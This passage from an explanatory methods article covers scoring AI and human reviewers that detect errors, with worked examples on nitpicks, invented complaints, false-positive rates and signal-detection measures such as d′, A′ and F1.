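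With only two reviewers, the data cannot show how strongly the reviewers' catches depend on each other. The data give three counts (flaws found only by the first reviewer, only by the second, and by both), but there are four unknowns: the total number of flaws, the two catch rates and the strength of the dependence. In *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis for Two-Stream Capture-Recapture in Epidemiological Surveillance*, Chen fixes the unidentifiable quantity at assumed values and examines how the estimated total changes.

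The estimated total number of possible criticisms also depends on how strictly criticisms are matched. *Learning Checklists* found that when two committees reviewed the same papers, one committee restated about one in eight of the other's criticisms exactly, but raised about one in three at some level of detail. If each committee had made 24 criticisms, three exact matches would imply a total of 192 possible criticisms, while eight looser matches would imply 72.

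### Mistakes in published AI papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured precision on unplanted flaws and the hit rate on planted errors. Its Correctness Checker uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as invalid derivations, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. A second GPT-5 step removes suspected false positives and marks mistakes that might be substantive, meaning they could change some results, alter the interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader. The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them and an average of 4.66 per paper.

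To estimate precision, the researchers randomly chose 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake. They reviewed the 316 flags in these papers themselves and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. False positives often came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion lost a square root and the checker flagged the resulting formula.

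The annotators judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes, about a third, to be substantive. The checker marked 76, and the two agreed on 62. One substantive mistake, in a paper on optimal control, invalidated three of its four main theoretical results. A typical minor one was a reference to Figure 7 in text describing Figure 2. Because the sample included only papers with a suspected substantive mistake, the proportion among all published papers may well be lower. Bianchi and colleagues warn that annotators disagreed among themselves about what was substantive, so the exact count is uncertain.

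The checker also proposed 207 fixes for 240 confirmed mistakes. The researchers accepted 157, which is 75.8% of the fixes offered but 65% of the mistakes.

To measure the hit rate, which they call recall, the researchers took five papers that members of the team had co-written, made three copies of each, and planted six errors in every copy, 90 in all. The checker found an average of 60.0% of these over three runs. It did best on mathematics and formulas (66.7%), followed by tables and figures (61.9%), text (55.9%) and cross-references (53.8%). The hit rate excludes any mistakes already in the five papers.

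The 83.2% and 60.0% figures describe different papers and different errors. Of the errors the checker reported in 60 published papers, 83.2% were real, but nobody knows how many it missed there. It found 60.0% of the errors that the researchers wrote for five other papers, a figure that doesn't count false complaints about those papers. An F1 score calculated from the two would not describe the checker's performance on any actual set of documents.

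Combining them requires the error-seeding assumption. If the checker also finds 60% of unplanted flaws, the 263 confirmed mistakes it found imply a total of about 438 in the 60 papers, with 175 still undiscovered. If its true rate is 30%, the total is nearly 880. The rate may be lower for unplanted flaws because a paper's authors and peer reviewers will have removed many of the easy ones before publication, whereas nobody had screened the planted errors. Adjudicating every complaint about the 15 altered copies would have given a precision and a hit rate for the same material, and a count of unplanted flaws to compare with the planted ones.

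## Counting trivial and invented complaints

An unhelpful complaint may be a nitpick, which is true but too minor to matter for the task, or an invented complaint, which describes a problem that does not exist. The complaints about the Python averaging function included one of each. The function lacks a comment explaining its purpose, so asking for one is a nitpick, at least for someone who only wants to know whether the function works. The complaint that line 3 rounds the average down is invented.

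A reader can ignore a nitpick or use it to make a small improvement, but has to examine the document to discover that an invented complaint is false, and may "correct" something that was already right. A critic that invents problems needs to become more accurate, while one that nitpicks needs to get better at judging what is worth mentioning.

A score that combines trivial and invented complaints does not show which remedy a critic needs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) scores AI code reviewers partly by a Usefulness Rate, the share of comments that identify the known defect or make some other valid suggestion. False and irrelevant comments lower the rate equally. Suggestions about style count as valid, so some nitpicks raise it. Google's Gemini Code Assist scored 78.0% on usefulness but found only 8.1% of the known defects. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes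 a benchmark with nitpicks removed from the answer key, so an AI reviewer's nitpick matches nothing in the key, just as an invented complaint would. By contrast, *HalluJudge* (2026) measures only invention. It uses language models to detect review comments that do not fit the code, with an F1 score of 0.85. A true but trivial comment should pass this check.

Whether a true complaint is trivial depends on what the reader wants to do. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* defines nitpicks as "small complaints that are unhelpful". A complaint about a missing comment hardly helps someone who will run a program once, but it may help a team that will maintain the program for years. Researchers therefore need to tell judges what the review is for and give them examples of minor complaints.

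They also can't rely on the critic's own labels. CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer, gives its comments labels such as "Potential issue" and "Nitpick". *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) uses these labels to sort comments but doesn't treat them as an ordered scale of severity.

### Formulas and a worked example

Suppose two critics, P and Q, each review the same ten documents.

| | Critic P | Critic Q |
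|---|---|---|
| Important errors found | 16 | 14 |
| Nitpicks | 30 | 5 |
| Invented complaints | 4 | 6 |
| All complaints | 50 | 25 |
| Critiques with at least one nitpick | 10 | 5 |
| Critiques with at least one invented complaint | 4 | 2 |

Let D be the number of documents, nᵢ the number of complaints about document i, and fᵢ the number of those complaints that are invented. There are three simple ways to score invented complaints, and the same formulas work for nitpicks.

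| Measure of invention | Formula | Critic P | Critic Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no flag per critique | (number of documents with fᵢ ≥ 1) / D | 40% | 20% |
| Count per document | Σfᵢ / D | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Share of complaints | Σfᵢ / Σnᵢ | 8% | 24% |

Q invents more problems than P but looks better on the yes/no flag, because all six of its invented problems are in two critiques. The count per document is the best guide to how many false complaints a reader must deal with. The share of complaints that are invented indicates how far to trust a complaint picked at random, but a critic can lower it by adding true but trivial complaints. If P made 50 more nitpicks, its share would fall from 8% to 4%, but the reader would still have four invented complaints to deal with.

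A share is also undefined when a critic makes no complaints. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), the company's account of its code review bot, measures the share of the bot's suggestions that programmers adopt and treats a review without suggestions as perfect. Such a review gets a perfect score even if the code is faulty, so reports of this kind of score should also give a hit rate.

P makes fewer invented complaints than Q, both in number and as a share of its total, but many more trivial ones. Merging the two faults would hide this difference and make P look much worse, with 34 unhelpful complaints out of 50 (68%) against 11 out of 25 for Q (44%).

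A severity-weighted score combines the counts but lets the analyst say how much each kind of complaint matters. With E important errors found, T nitpicks and F invented complaints, a simple version is

score = E − aT − bF

The weights a and b express the cost of a nitpick and of an invented complaint in units of one important error. If a is 0.05, for instance, twenty nitpicks cancel out one important error. Setting b to 1 gives these scores:

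| Weight on a nitpick (a) | Critic P | Critic Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.5 | 7.75 |
| 0.16 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

P scores higher than Q when a is below 0.16, and Q scores higher when a is above it. A team checking software for a medical device might accept P's thirty nitpicks to find two additional important errors, while a team with little time might prefer Q. The crossing point also depends on b. If the penalty for an invented complaint equals the credit for two important errors, P scores higher until a reaches 0.24, because Q invents more complaints. Publishing the separate counts lets readers apply their own weights, which they cannot do with a single score.

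Weighting findings by severity can change which model ranks higher. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models on 150 code samples and concluded that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed code better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. That conclusion holds only if every error matters equally. Haiku had the higher F1 score, 0.365 to 0.343. But Sonnet led by 0.543 to 0.485 when they counted critical findings four times as much as medium ones and low-severity findings half as much.

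### The ratings of CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues kept nitpicks and invented problems separate in their study of CriticGPT, but used a yes/no question for each. Contractors judged whether a critique had "≥ 1 NITPICK" and whether it had "≥ 1 FAKE PROBLEM", again on seven-point scales, where 7 meant yes. The scale measures the contractor's certainty, not the number of faults, so a critique gets a 7 whether it has one fake problem or ten.

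A yes to whether a critique contains an invented complaint also becomes more likely with every complaint the critic adds. If each complaint has a 15% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a critique with two complaints has a 28% chance of containing at least one invented complaint. The chance is 48% with four complaints and 73% with eight, although the critic is equally reliable in all three cases.

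The main comparison used bugs that contractors had already noticed in ChatGPT's answers, which are closer to naturally occurring errors than planted bugs are. Critiques by humans had the lowest rates of both nitpicks and fake problems, critiques by ChatGPT with a suitable prompt had the highest, and CriticGPT's were in between. When people edited a CriticGPT critique, the rates fell between those of CriticGPT and those of people working alone. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT's rates were still quite high.

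The human advantage may come partly from brevity, since contractors made fewer comments without AI help. Longer lists of complaints caught more bugs but were also more likely to include something spurious. The flags therefore show that human critiques were less likely to contain a fake problem, but they can't show that each human complaint was more likely to be true.

Some of CriticGPT's published samples contain complaints that are partly trivial and partly invented. In one, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only from a directory called "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly flagged the function's check as insecure, because a directory with a similar name could pass it. Its output also said that opening files for reading only could create "unintended vulnerabilities". The function did open files that way, but nobody had asked for more, and read-only access is normally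 safer. McAleese and colleagues say in the caption that CriticGPT overstated the severity of its other complaints. A contractor could reasonably record this one as a nitpick, a fake problem or both. Asking separately whether the alleged fact is true and whether the alleged severity is right would remove the ambiguity.

### Forty-five scientists rate single complaints

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected ratings of individual complaints, which avoids the problems of using one flag for a whole critique. They split the published peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into single criticisms. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields.

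The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated, and rejected it if they had any doubt. They rated importance only for correct criticisms. "Significant" meant that acting on the criticism would improve the paper, "marginally significant" covered typos and matters of style worth keeping in the review, and "not significant" meant that the review would be better without it. If a criticism was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the evidence was sufficient. A false criticism therefore can't earn credit for how important it would have been if true.

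Each scientist also picked the best and worst human review of the paper. The percentages below come from the published counts, which include a criticism twice if two scientists rated it.

| Reviewer | Incorrect | Correct but not significant | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 7% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 7% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 17% | 6% | 23% |
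| Worst-rated human | 14% | 28% | 42% |

The best-rated human and the three AI reviewers have nearly the same combined figures for wrong and trivial complaints. However, the AI reviewers' complaints were wrong at least twice as often as the human's, while the human's were trivial about twice as often as theirs or more.

The difference in triviality partly results from the study's design. Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to raise at most five issues and to leave out minor ones, but gave the human reviewers no such instructions. The similar totals also depend on a narrow definition of a nitpick. If we also count marginally significant criticisms as nitpicks, the combined figure rises to 50% for the best-rated human and 41% for GPT-5.2.

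Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, significant and sufficiently supported. Averaged over papers, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met this standard, compared with 48.2% of the best-rated human's. The other two AI reviewers scored slightly higher than the human, but chance could explain the differences. The survey labelled the AI reviews as such, so the scientists' opinions of AI may have affected their ratings.

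Making a false criticism and pointing out a typo both score zero on this measure. If false criticisms lost points instead, GPT-5.2's lead might disappear. About 59% of its criticisms were correct and significant, compared with 50% for the best-rated human, but 13% of its criticisms were wrong, compared with 6% of the human's. If a significant criticism earns one point, a false one loses b points and everything else scores zero, the human overtakes GPT-5.2 once b exceeds about 1.3. An author who must rebut every false criticism in writing might well choose a higher value.

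The comparison also changes if we count faults per review. The scientists made 109 assessments of papers, some covering the same paper twice. Dividing by that number gives roughly 0.7 incorrect criticisms per review for the best-rated human and 0.5 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's criticisms were less likely to be correct, but the human reviews had more incorrect ones because they were much longer. They also had about 5.2 significant criticisms per review, against 2.4 for GPT-5.2.

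On the 27 papers that two scientists assessed, they agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time and on significance 59.9% of the time. How much harder significance seems to judge than correctness depends on the measure of agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about the same for both, at 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance, because most criticisms were correct and two scientists would often agree on correctness by chance. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a correction that such imbalances affect less, and it gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. On either measure, readers should put little confidence in a small difference in nitpick rates between two reviewers.

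The scientists' comments help to explain the disagreement about importance. They complained most often that the AI reviewers didn't know a field's norms. GPT-5.2, for example, objected that a particle physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who assessed this objection agreed that the details were missing, but said that researchers at CERN keep them internally and aren't expected to publish them. The objection was true but irrelevant by the field's conventions, though a reader who thought the field ought to publish more might have called it significant.

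### What trivial complaints cost

Readers spend time on nitpicks even if they then ignore them. Counting repeat assessments, the 45 scientists averaged about seven minutes per rating. At that pace, P's thirty nitpicks would take three and a half hours to assess, and Q's five would take about 35 minutes. The actual times are probably shorter, because the scientists were assessing criticisms carefully for research, while an author can dismiss an obvious triviality in seconds.

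Nitpicks can also prolong a review. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how a reviewer leaves a few nitpicks about variable names, the programmer replies and the cycle repeats. The median wait for a first review at the company was often several hours, so another round could delay a change by far more time than it takes to fix the nitpicks.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a developer survey in which 53% said that AI comments were too wordy or complex at least half the time, and 54% said that AI reviewers missed important issues at least that often. A team that suppresses complaints to solve the first problem may make the second one worse.

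Another objection to penalizing nitpicks is that a minor error can be a sign of a major one. In a paper that Kim and colleagues studied, a formula for a quantum wavefunction gave two components the same label, which looks like a slip in notation. GPT-5.2, the only reviewer to check this, opened the accompanying code and found that the software could build the wavefunction in two ways. The paper did not make clear which way had produced the results, so other researchers could not reproduce its central method with confidence.

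GPT-5.2 traced the inconsistency to its consequence, so its criticism was not a nitpick. A reviewer who noted only the duplicate label would have given the authors a clue, but the complaint would probably have been rated a nitpick. This is a reason to judge complaints by their consequences when someone has traced them, and to be cautious about large penalties when nobody has.

Researchers could estimate the value of such clues by investigating a random sample of nitpicks. If a share r of them leads to an important error that the reader would otherwise have missed, the net penalty for a nitpick is a − r. If r is 0.05, P's thirty nitpicks would lead to 1.5 further important errors on average, and a nitpick would earn a net bonus whenever a is below 0.05. The scientists' ratings can't be used to estimate r, because the scientists assessed each criticism as written and did not investigate what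 else it might have uncovered.

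## Clean documents and the denominator of a false-alarm rate

A false-alarm rate is less reliable if some of the documents treated as clean have natural flaws, because the scorer will record a false alarm whenever a rater correctly notices one of these flaws.

Rater A, from the earlier example, caught 30 of 50 planted errors and flagged 5 of 50 sound documents, for a d′ of 1.53. Suppose ten of the 50 supposedly clean documents contain a serious natural flaw, which A notices as often as a planted one. A then flags six of those ten and four of the other 40. The measured false-alarm rate doubles to 20%, and d′ falls to about 1.1 if the hit rate stays the same. Rater C catches 80% of errors and so notices more of the natural flaws, which makes C's d′ fall further, from 2.1 to 1.5.

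### Where clean documents come from

The easiest clean document to obtain is the unmodified original. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) treated papers accepted at major AI conferences as sound, though they acknowledged that some may not be. Many probably aren't if small mistakes count, since Bianchi and colleagues confirmed most of the mistakes they checked in papers from similar venues.

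Researchers can also have people verify that documents are sound, which takes more work. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 pull requests that needed changes and 500 that did not. A language model read each discussion three times to find changes that reviewers had requested. The researchers then discarded pull requests in which an algorithm found problems that programmers had fixed only later, and two graduate students independently checked each remaining case. The researchers also matched the two groups on features such as the number of lines changed, so that a tool could not tell them apart by size. They count any comment on a clean pull request as false, although they accept that a few hidden bugs may remain.

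Verifying that documents are clean takes a lot of work, so clean sets are often small. *Sphinx* (2026), another code-review benchmark, has 450 buggy examples and 50 confirmed bug-free ones for each programming language. With 50 clean examples, each false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by two percentage points.

A verified document is clean only by the standard the verifier applied. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests whether models notice facts missing from clinical notes. Its clean notes contain every fact on a checked list but may omit other facts from the full transcript, so some apparent false alarms may point to real omissions. The paper therefore treats its false-alarm rates as upper bounds. In a related test on real notes, changing the standard raised the share of notes with something reportable from 27.8% to 96.5%.

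Matched pairs avoid some of these problems. The two versions of a document differ only in the planted error, as in the restaurant study. Any natural flaw is in both versions, so it cannot by itself make a rater seem able to tell them apart. It can still lead the rater to flag both, which hides a real ability to detect the planted error. People who see both versions may remember the first, so it is safer to give each version to different people. A model can review them in separate sessions.

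*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers, each with an original and an altered version. The median proposal has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2% of the text. An edit might give one method more tuning than its rival. The original only has to be sounder than the altered version on the edited point, so it may have other flaws. The researchers estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid, based on a sample judged by human validators.

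The researchers showed models both proposals and asked which was sounder. This format doesn't require a flawless document, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because the model must always choose one of the two. The order in which the proposals appear also matters. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in about 66% of presentations, but it chose the original in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

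Planting an error also requires editing the paper, and a reviewer might react to the edit rather than the error. To check, Dycke and Gurevych used a model to alter copies of papers in two ways. In some copies it broke the paper's reasoning, for instance by turning a correlation into a causal claim. In others it made changes that should not affect soundness, such as switching between American and British spelling. None of the automatic reviewers they tested, including ones built on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, responded significantly more strongly to the broken reasoning than to the harmless edits. Reviews varied a lot even between copies with harmless edits, so comparing one review of a clean copy with one review of a flawed copy could easily mislead.

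Controls can also target a particular shortcut. Shah and colleagues tested whether models notice citations of replaced internet standards. As controls, they included correct answers that cited an older document which a newer one had updated but not replaced. A model that objects whenever a newer document exists will fail on these. However, a replacement usually repeats much of the old document's abstract, while an update does not, and the researchers noticed this difference only after running the test. Some models may therefore have passed the controls by comparing abstracts, without working out whether the older document was still in force.

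### Three quantities called a false-positive rate

Suppose a critic reviews 20 clean documents that contain no errors and 20 with one planted error each. It gives a verdict on every document and lists its complaints about the ones it flags.

| | Clean documents (20) | Documents with a planted error (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents flagged | 6 | 16 |
| Correct complaints | 0 | 16 |
| False complaints | 24 | 8 |

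Papers use the name "false-positive rate" for at least three things that we can calculate from this table.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clean documents flagged | 6 / 20 | 30% |
| False complaints per clean document | 24 / 20 | 1.2 |
| Share of all complaints that are false | (24 + 8) / (24 + 8 + 16) | 67% |

The F in the formula for d′ must be the share of clean documents that were flagged. It represents the proportion of the clean curve above the threshold, so each clean document must count once, as either flagged or passed. With a hit rate of 80% and an F of 30%, d′ is 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37.

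The number of false complaints per document can exceed 1, where z is undefined. Even when the number is below 1, z would be wrong, because one document with twelve false complaints would count as much as twelve documents with one each.

Using the share of complaints that are false in place of F is a harder mistake to spot, because that share always lies between 0 and 1. Putting 67% into the formula gives a "d′" of 0.41. Now suppose the study had 100 documents with planted errors instead of 20, and the critic behaved as before. It would make 80 correct complaints and 64 false ones, so the share would fall to 44% and the "d′" would rise to 0.98, even though the critic's ability has not changed and F is still 30%. Restricting the calculation to clean documents doesn't help, since every complaint about a truly sound document is false and the share is 100% for any critic that complains at all.

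Zeng and colleagues designed their clean set to measure a false-positive rate, but they discuss it mainly through precision and the average number of false positives per pull request. The best-scoring combination, the tool PR-Review running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.10 false positives per pull request. That could mean about one on nearly every pull request or eleven on one in ten. The published precision and recall suggest that the average also includes pull requests that needed changes, where a complaint counts as false if it matches no listed issue. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, notes that unmatched complaints also count as false in SPOT, a set of published papers with errors that their authors have acknowledged.

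Even with the right denominator, hits and false alarms must be counted by the same rule. If a hit requires a match with the planted error but any complaint about a clean document counts as a false alarm, a critic that makes one irrelevant complaint about every document has a hit rate of 0 and a false-alarm rate of 100%. With 20 documents of each kind and the usual adjustment for extreme rates, its d′ is about −3.9. It should be 0, because the critic treats all documents alike. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping two counts for correct answers, one of complaints that the cited document was out of date or not yet published, and one of complaints of any kind.

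### Twelve AI reviewers and thirty preprints

Zubeldia and colleagues measured detection and false positives on the same papers. They took 15 astrophysics preprints from 22 April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from 15 July 2026, all at most 20 pages long and too recent to be in the training data of the models they used. Reviewers saw four versions of each paper, one clean and three with four planted errors each. Each altered copy had one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind. Across the three altered copies, each type appeared once at each severity (subtle, clear and blatant). One astrophysics paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so there were 357 planted errors in total.

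A subtle numerical error changed the upper end of a range in an abstract from 0.34 to 0.35. A clear one changed 4 minutes to 6 in a statement that a calculation had sped up about 200 times, from 13 hours to 4 minutes. A blatant one changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in the abstract but left 14 in the main text. More severe errors were not always easier to find. On the machine-learning papers, reviewers found 71% of the subtle general errors, which included typos such as "affect" for "effect", but only 45% of the clear ones.

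Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each served as two reviewers, one with a single-sentence request for a referee report and one with a structured prompt of 978 lines. Claude Code, a programming agent that could run calculations, also served as two reviewers, one with each prompt. The other four reviewers were Skepthical, the researchers' own system; the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which they ran only on astrophysics; and two small models trained for reviewing, OpenReviewer-8B and the PaperAudit-Bench detector.

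Detection ranged from 1.1% for OpenReviewer-8B on astrophysics to 81.1% for GPT-5.5 with the structured prompt on machine learning. Skepthical had the highest rate on astrophysics, 70.6%, and the second highest on machine learning, 76.7%. On astrophysics it found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers, whereas Claude Code was able to retrieve them but never did.

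To measure false positives, the researchers used the 15 clean copies in each field. GPT-4.1 extracted the definite complaints from each review, leaving out tentative ones. The published false-positive rate is the share of these complaints that judge models and automatic checks found clearly false, rather than true or ambiguous. It therefore cannot serve as F.

The two small models had the highest rates. Every other system was below 9% on astrophysics. On machine learning, six of the other nine were below 10%, and the three models with the structured prompt ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%. Skepthical had 2.8% on astrophysics and 4.0% on machine learning. The rates could be this low only because the clean copies were not flawless. Reviewers made many complaints about them, and the judges found most of these true or at least arguable.

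Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the systems built on frontier models, 30% of these complaints were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general complaints. They made up half of all false positives in both fields. The same models were often good at finding planted mathematical errors, and GPT-5.5 with the structured prompt caught 91% of those in the machine-learning papers. A low threshold for questioning equations could produce both results. But the figures also depend on Skepthical's mathematics module, which judged these complaints.

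The false-positive figures also distinguish prompts with similar detection rates. A third prompt, of 471 words, named the four kinds of error without detailed instructions. On astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 found 52.5% of the planted errors with this prompt and 53.3% with the long one, but 19.3% of its complaints about clean copies were false with the short prompt, compared with 5.2% with the long one.

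### When fewer false positives give a higher rate

GPT-5.5's results on the machine-learning papers show how much depends on the denominator.

| | One-sentence prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Complaints about the 15 clean copies | 131 | 69 |
| False positives | 12 | 9 |
| False positives per clean copy | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Share of complaints that were false | 9.2% | 13.0% |

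With the structured prompt, GPT-5.5 found more planted errors and produced fewer false positives, but its false-positive rate rose. This happened because total complaints fell by almost half while false positives fell by only a quarter. The structured prompt mainly reduced general complaints, which are rarely false and had kept the rate low.

The structured prompt produced three fewer false complaints, which would save an author a little work in answering them, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance. An author who wants to hear about natural flaws might prefer the one-sentence prompt, which produced 119 complaints that the judges did not reject, compared with 60 from the structured prompt. We can't calculate how d′ changed from these counts, because the 12 false positives could have been in one paper or spread over twelve, and the reviewers gave no verdict on whether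 each paper was sound.

### What to do with ambiguous complaints

Zubeldia and colleagues keep ambiguous complaints in the denominator but not in the numerator, which has the same effect as counting them as true. An analyst could also exclude them from both or count them as false. To see how much the choice matters, suppose that 40 of GPT-5.5's 131 complaints and 9 of its 69 were ambiguous. The totals are real, but the 40 and the 9 are invented.

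| Treatment of ambiguous complaints | One-sentence prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Count as not false | 12 / 131 = 9% | 9 / 69 = 13% |
| Leave out | 12 / 91 = 13% | 9 / 60 = 15% |
| Count as false | 52 / 131 = 40% | 18 / 69 = 26% |

With these numbers, the one-sentence prompt has the lower rate under the first two treatments and a much higher one under the third. Counting ambiguous complaints as not false also rewards vague complaints. Publishing the ambiguous count beside the rate lets readers calculate all three versions.

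### How few studies test clean papers

Zubeldia and colleagues compare their work with eleven earlier AI peer-review systems and benchmarks. They credit only one, by Dycke and Gurevych, with a full test of false positives on clean papers, and give *PaperAudit-Bench* partial credit. The other nine, including *FLAWS*, get none. The comparison is a little harsh on some of the eleven, which are mainly reviewing systems and were not designed to measure error detection. It also leaves out code review, where *SWR-Bench* and *Sphinx* include clean examples.

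Even the study with full credit, by Dycke and Gurevych, does not provide a false-alarm rate (F). It compared the tone of reviews, their scores and how many soundness-related aspects they discussed. These measures can show whether a reviewer responds to broken reasoning, but not how often it judges a sound paper to be flawed.

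## Comparing d-prime, A-prime, AUC and F1

Rater A, from the earlier example, caught 30 of 50 planted errors and flagged 5 of 50 clean documents. Rater B caught 40 errors and flagged 12 clean documents. Their d′ scores are nearly equal, at 1.53 and 1.55, but B scores higher on F1, a measure common in machine learning, by 0.78 to 0.71. Both calculations are correct, but d′ and F1 measure different things.

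A rater who judges the same documents several times, each time with a looser threshold, produces a series of operating points. Plotting them with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A rater who guesses stays on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The better a rater tells flawed documents from clean ones, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner, where the rater catches every error and raises no false alarms. d′, A′ and AUC are meant to measure how good the whole curve is, while F1 scores one point on it. False alarms in this section are counted per document unless the text says otherwise.

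### d′ and unequal variance

To calculate d′, an analyst needs only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, but the formula assumes normal curves of equal width.

Planted errors give some reason to doubt the equal widths. A set of them usually runs from the obvious to the nearly invisible, which adds variation to the flawed documents that the clean ones lack. Suppose the clean curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the flawed curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ. With the threshold at k, z(F) is still −k, but z(H) is now (μ − k)/σ. If μ is 2 and σ is 1.5, the same rater gets these scores at three thresholds:

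| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 2.02 |
| 10% | 68% | 1.76 |
| 50% | 91% | 1.33 |

Only the threshold has moved, but d′ has fallen by a third, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the rater had become worse at seeing errors. If the clean documents vary more than the flawed ones, a rater who becomes more willing to flag appears instead to have become better at seeing errors. Testing more documents doesn't help, because the estimate converges on the wrong value.

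The usual remedy is an index called d_a, which divides the distance between the means by an average of the two standard deviations:

d_a = μ / √[(1 + σ²)/2]

When σ is 1, d_a equals d′. An analyst cannot estimate σ from one operating point, but can assume a value, compute μ as σz(H) − z(F), and check whether the conclusion still holds, which it does not for raters A and B.

| Assumed σ | d_a for rater A | d_a for rater B |
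|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.71 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| 1.5 | 1.30 | 1.54 |

The earlier conclusion that B merely flags more therefore depends on flawed and clean documents having equal variance. If flawed documents vary 1.5 times as much as clean ones, B is better at telling them apart.

In simple visual tasks, the widths are often unequal. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, reanalysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether a target was present. They used participants' confidence ratings to estimate an average σ of 1.52. The average d′ was 1.85, 29% higher than the average d_a of 1.43. People with stricter criteria had the most inflated d′ scores. Unequal variance may not account for the whole gap, because people's confidence often predicts their accuracy less well than the standard model implies,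 which also lowers d_a. Reading a paper for mistakes is also very different from looking for a faint target, so 1.5 is a reasonable value of σ to try, but not an estimate for document review.

### A′ and its hidden assumptions

A′ also uses one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Pollack and Norman proposed it in 1964 as a geometric estimate of the area under the ROC curve that would require no assumption about the shape of the evidence curves.

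Rater A's operating point has a false-alarm rate of 0.10 and a hit rate of 0.60. A could reach any point on the line from there down to (0, 0) by discarding a random share of their flags, and any point on the line up to (1, 1) by also flagging a random share of the documents they would have passed. Because A could reach these lines by guessing, A's curve should not run below them, so the area under them, 0.75, must lie under the curve. Similar reasoning excludes a region near the top left corner, because a rater who could reach it could use guesses to beat the observed point. The two triangles between these regions, with a total area of 0.194, may or may not lie under the curve. A′ adds half of that area to the 0.75, giving 0.847.

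In 1971 Grier published a formula that does this in one step. When H is at least as large as F,

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

If F is larger than H, the two swap places in the fraction, which is then subtracted from 0.5. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Rater A scores 0.85, B 0.86 and C 0.91.

Grier's formula made A′ popular. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, found 403 articles from 1970 to 1994 that cited the papers behind A′ and a companion measure of bias. They read a sample of 40. Researchers applied the measures to data in 28 of these, and in 25 of the 28 they justified the choice by saying that the measures were nonparametric or made no assumptions about distributions.

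Macmillan and Creelman argue that this justification is mistaken. Any sensitivity index implies a set of ROC curves, each joining the pairs of H and F that receive the same score. Those curves are consistent with only some distributions of evidence, even if the index's inventor had none in mind. At low values, the curves implied by A′ nearly match those from logistic distributions, which resemble normal ones. At high values, they match those from rectangular distributions, in which evidence is spread evenly over a limited range. ROC data from experiments do not support rectangular distributions, so A′ is least suitable for the best raters. Swets, a psychologist who worked on signal detection theory, made the general point that no analysis of hits and false alarms is model-free.

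A′ isn't quite the midpoint it was meant to be, either. An ROC curve that bends in only one direction cannot include both triangles completely, so the largest possible area is smaller than the formula supposes. Zhang and Mueller (2005), in *A Note on ROC Analysis and Non-Parametric Estimate of Sensitivity*, corrected an error in an earlier attempt to fix this and offered a replacement index, A. The calculation has three cases, which CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/sigdetinR* sets out as computer code. When F is at most 0.5 and H is at least 0.5,

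A = 0.75 + (H − F)/4 − F(1 − H)

This gives 0.835 for rater A and 0.842 for B, so in this example the correction makes little difference.

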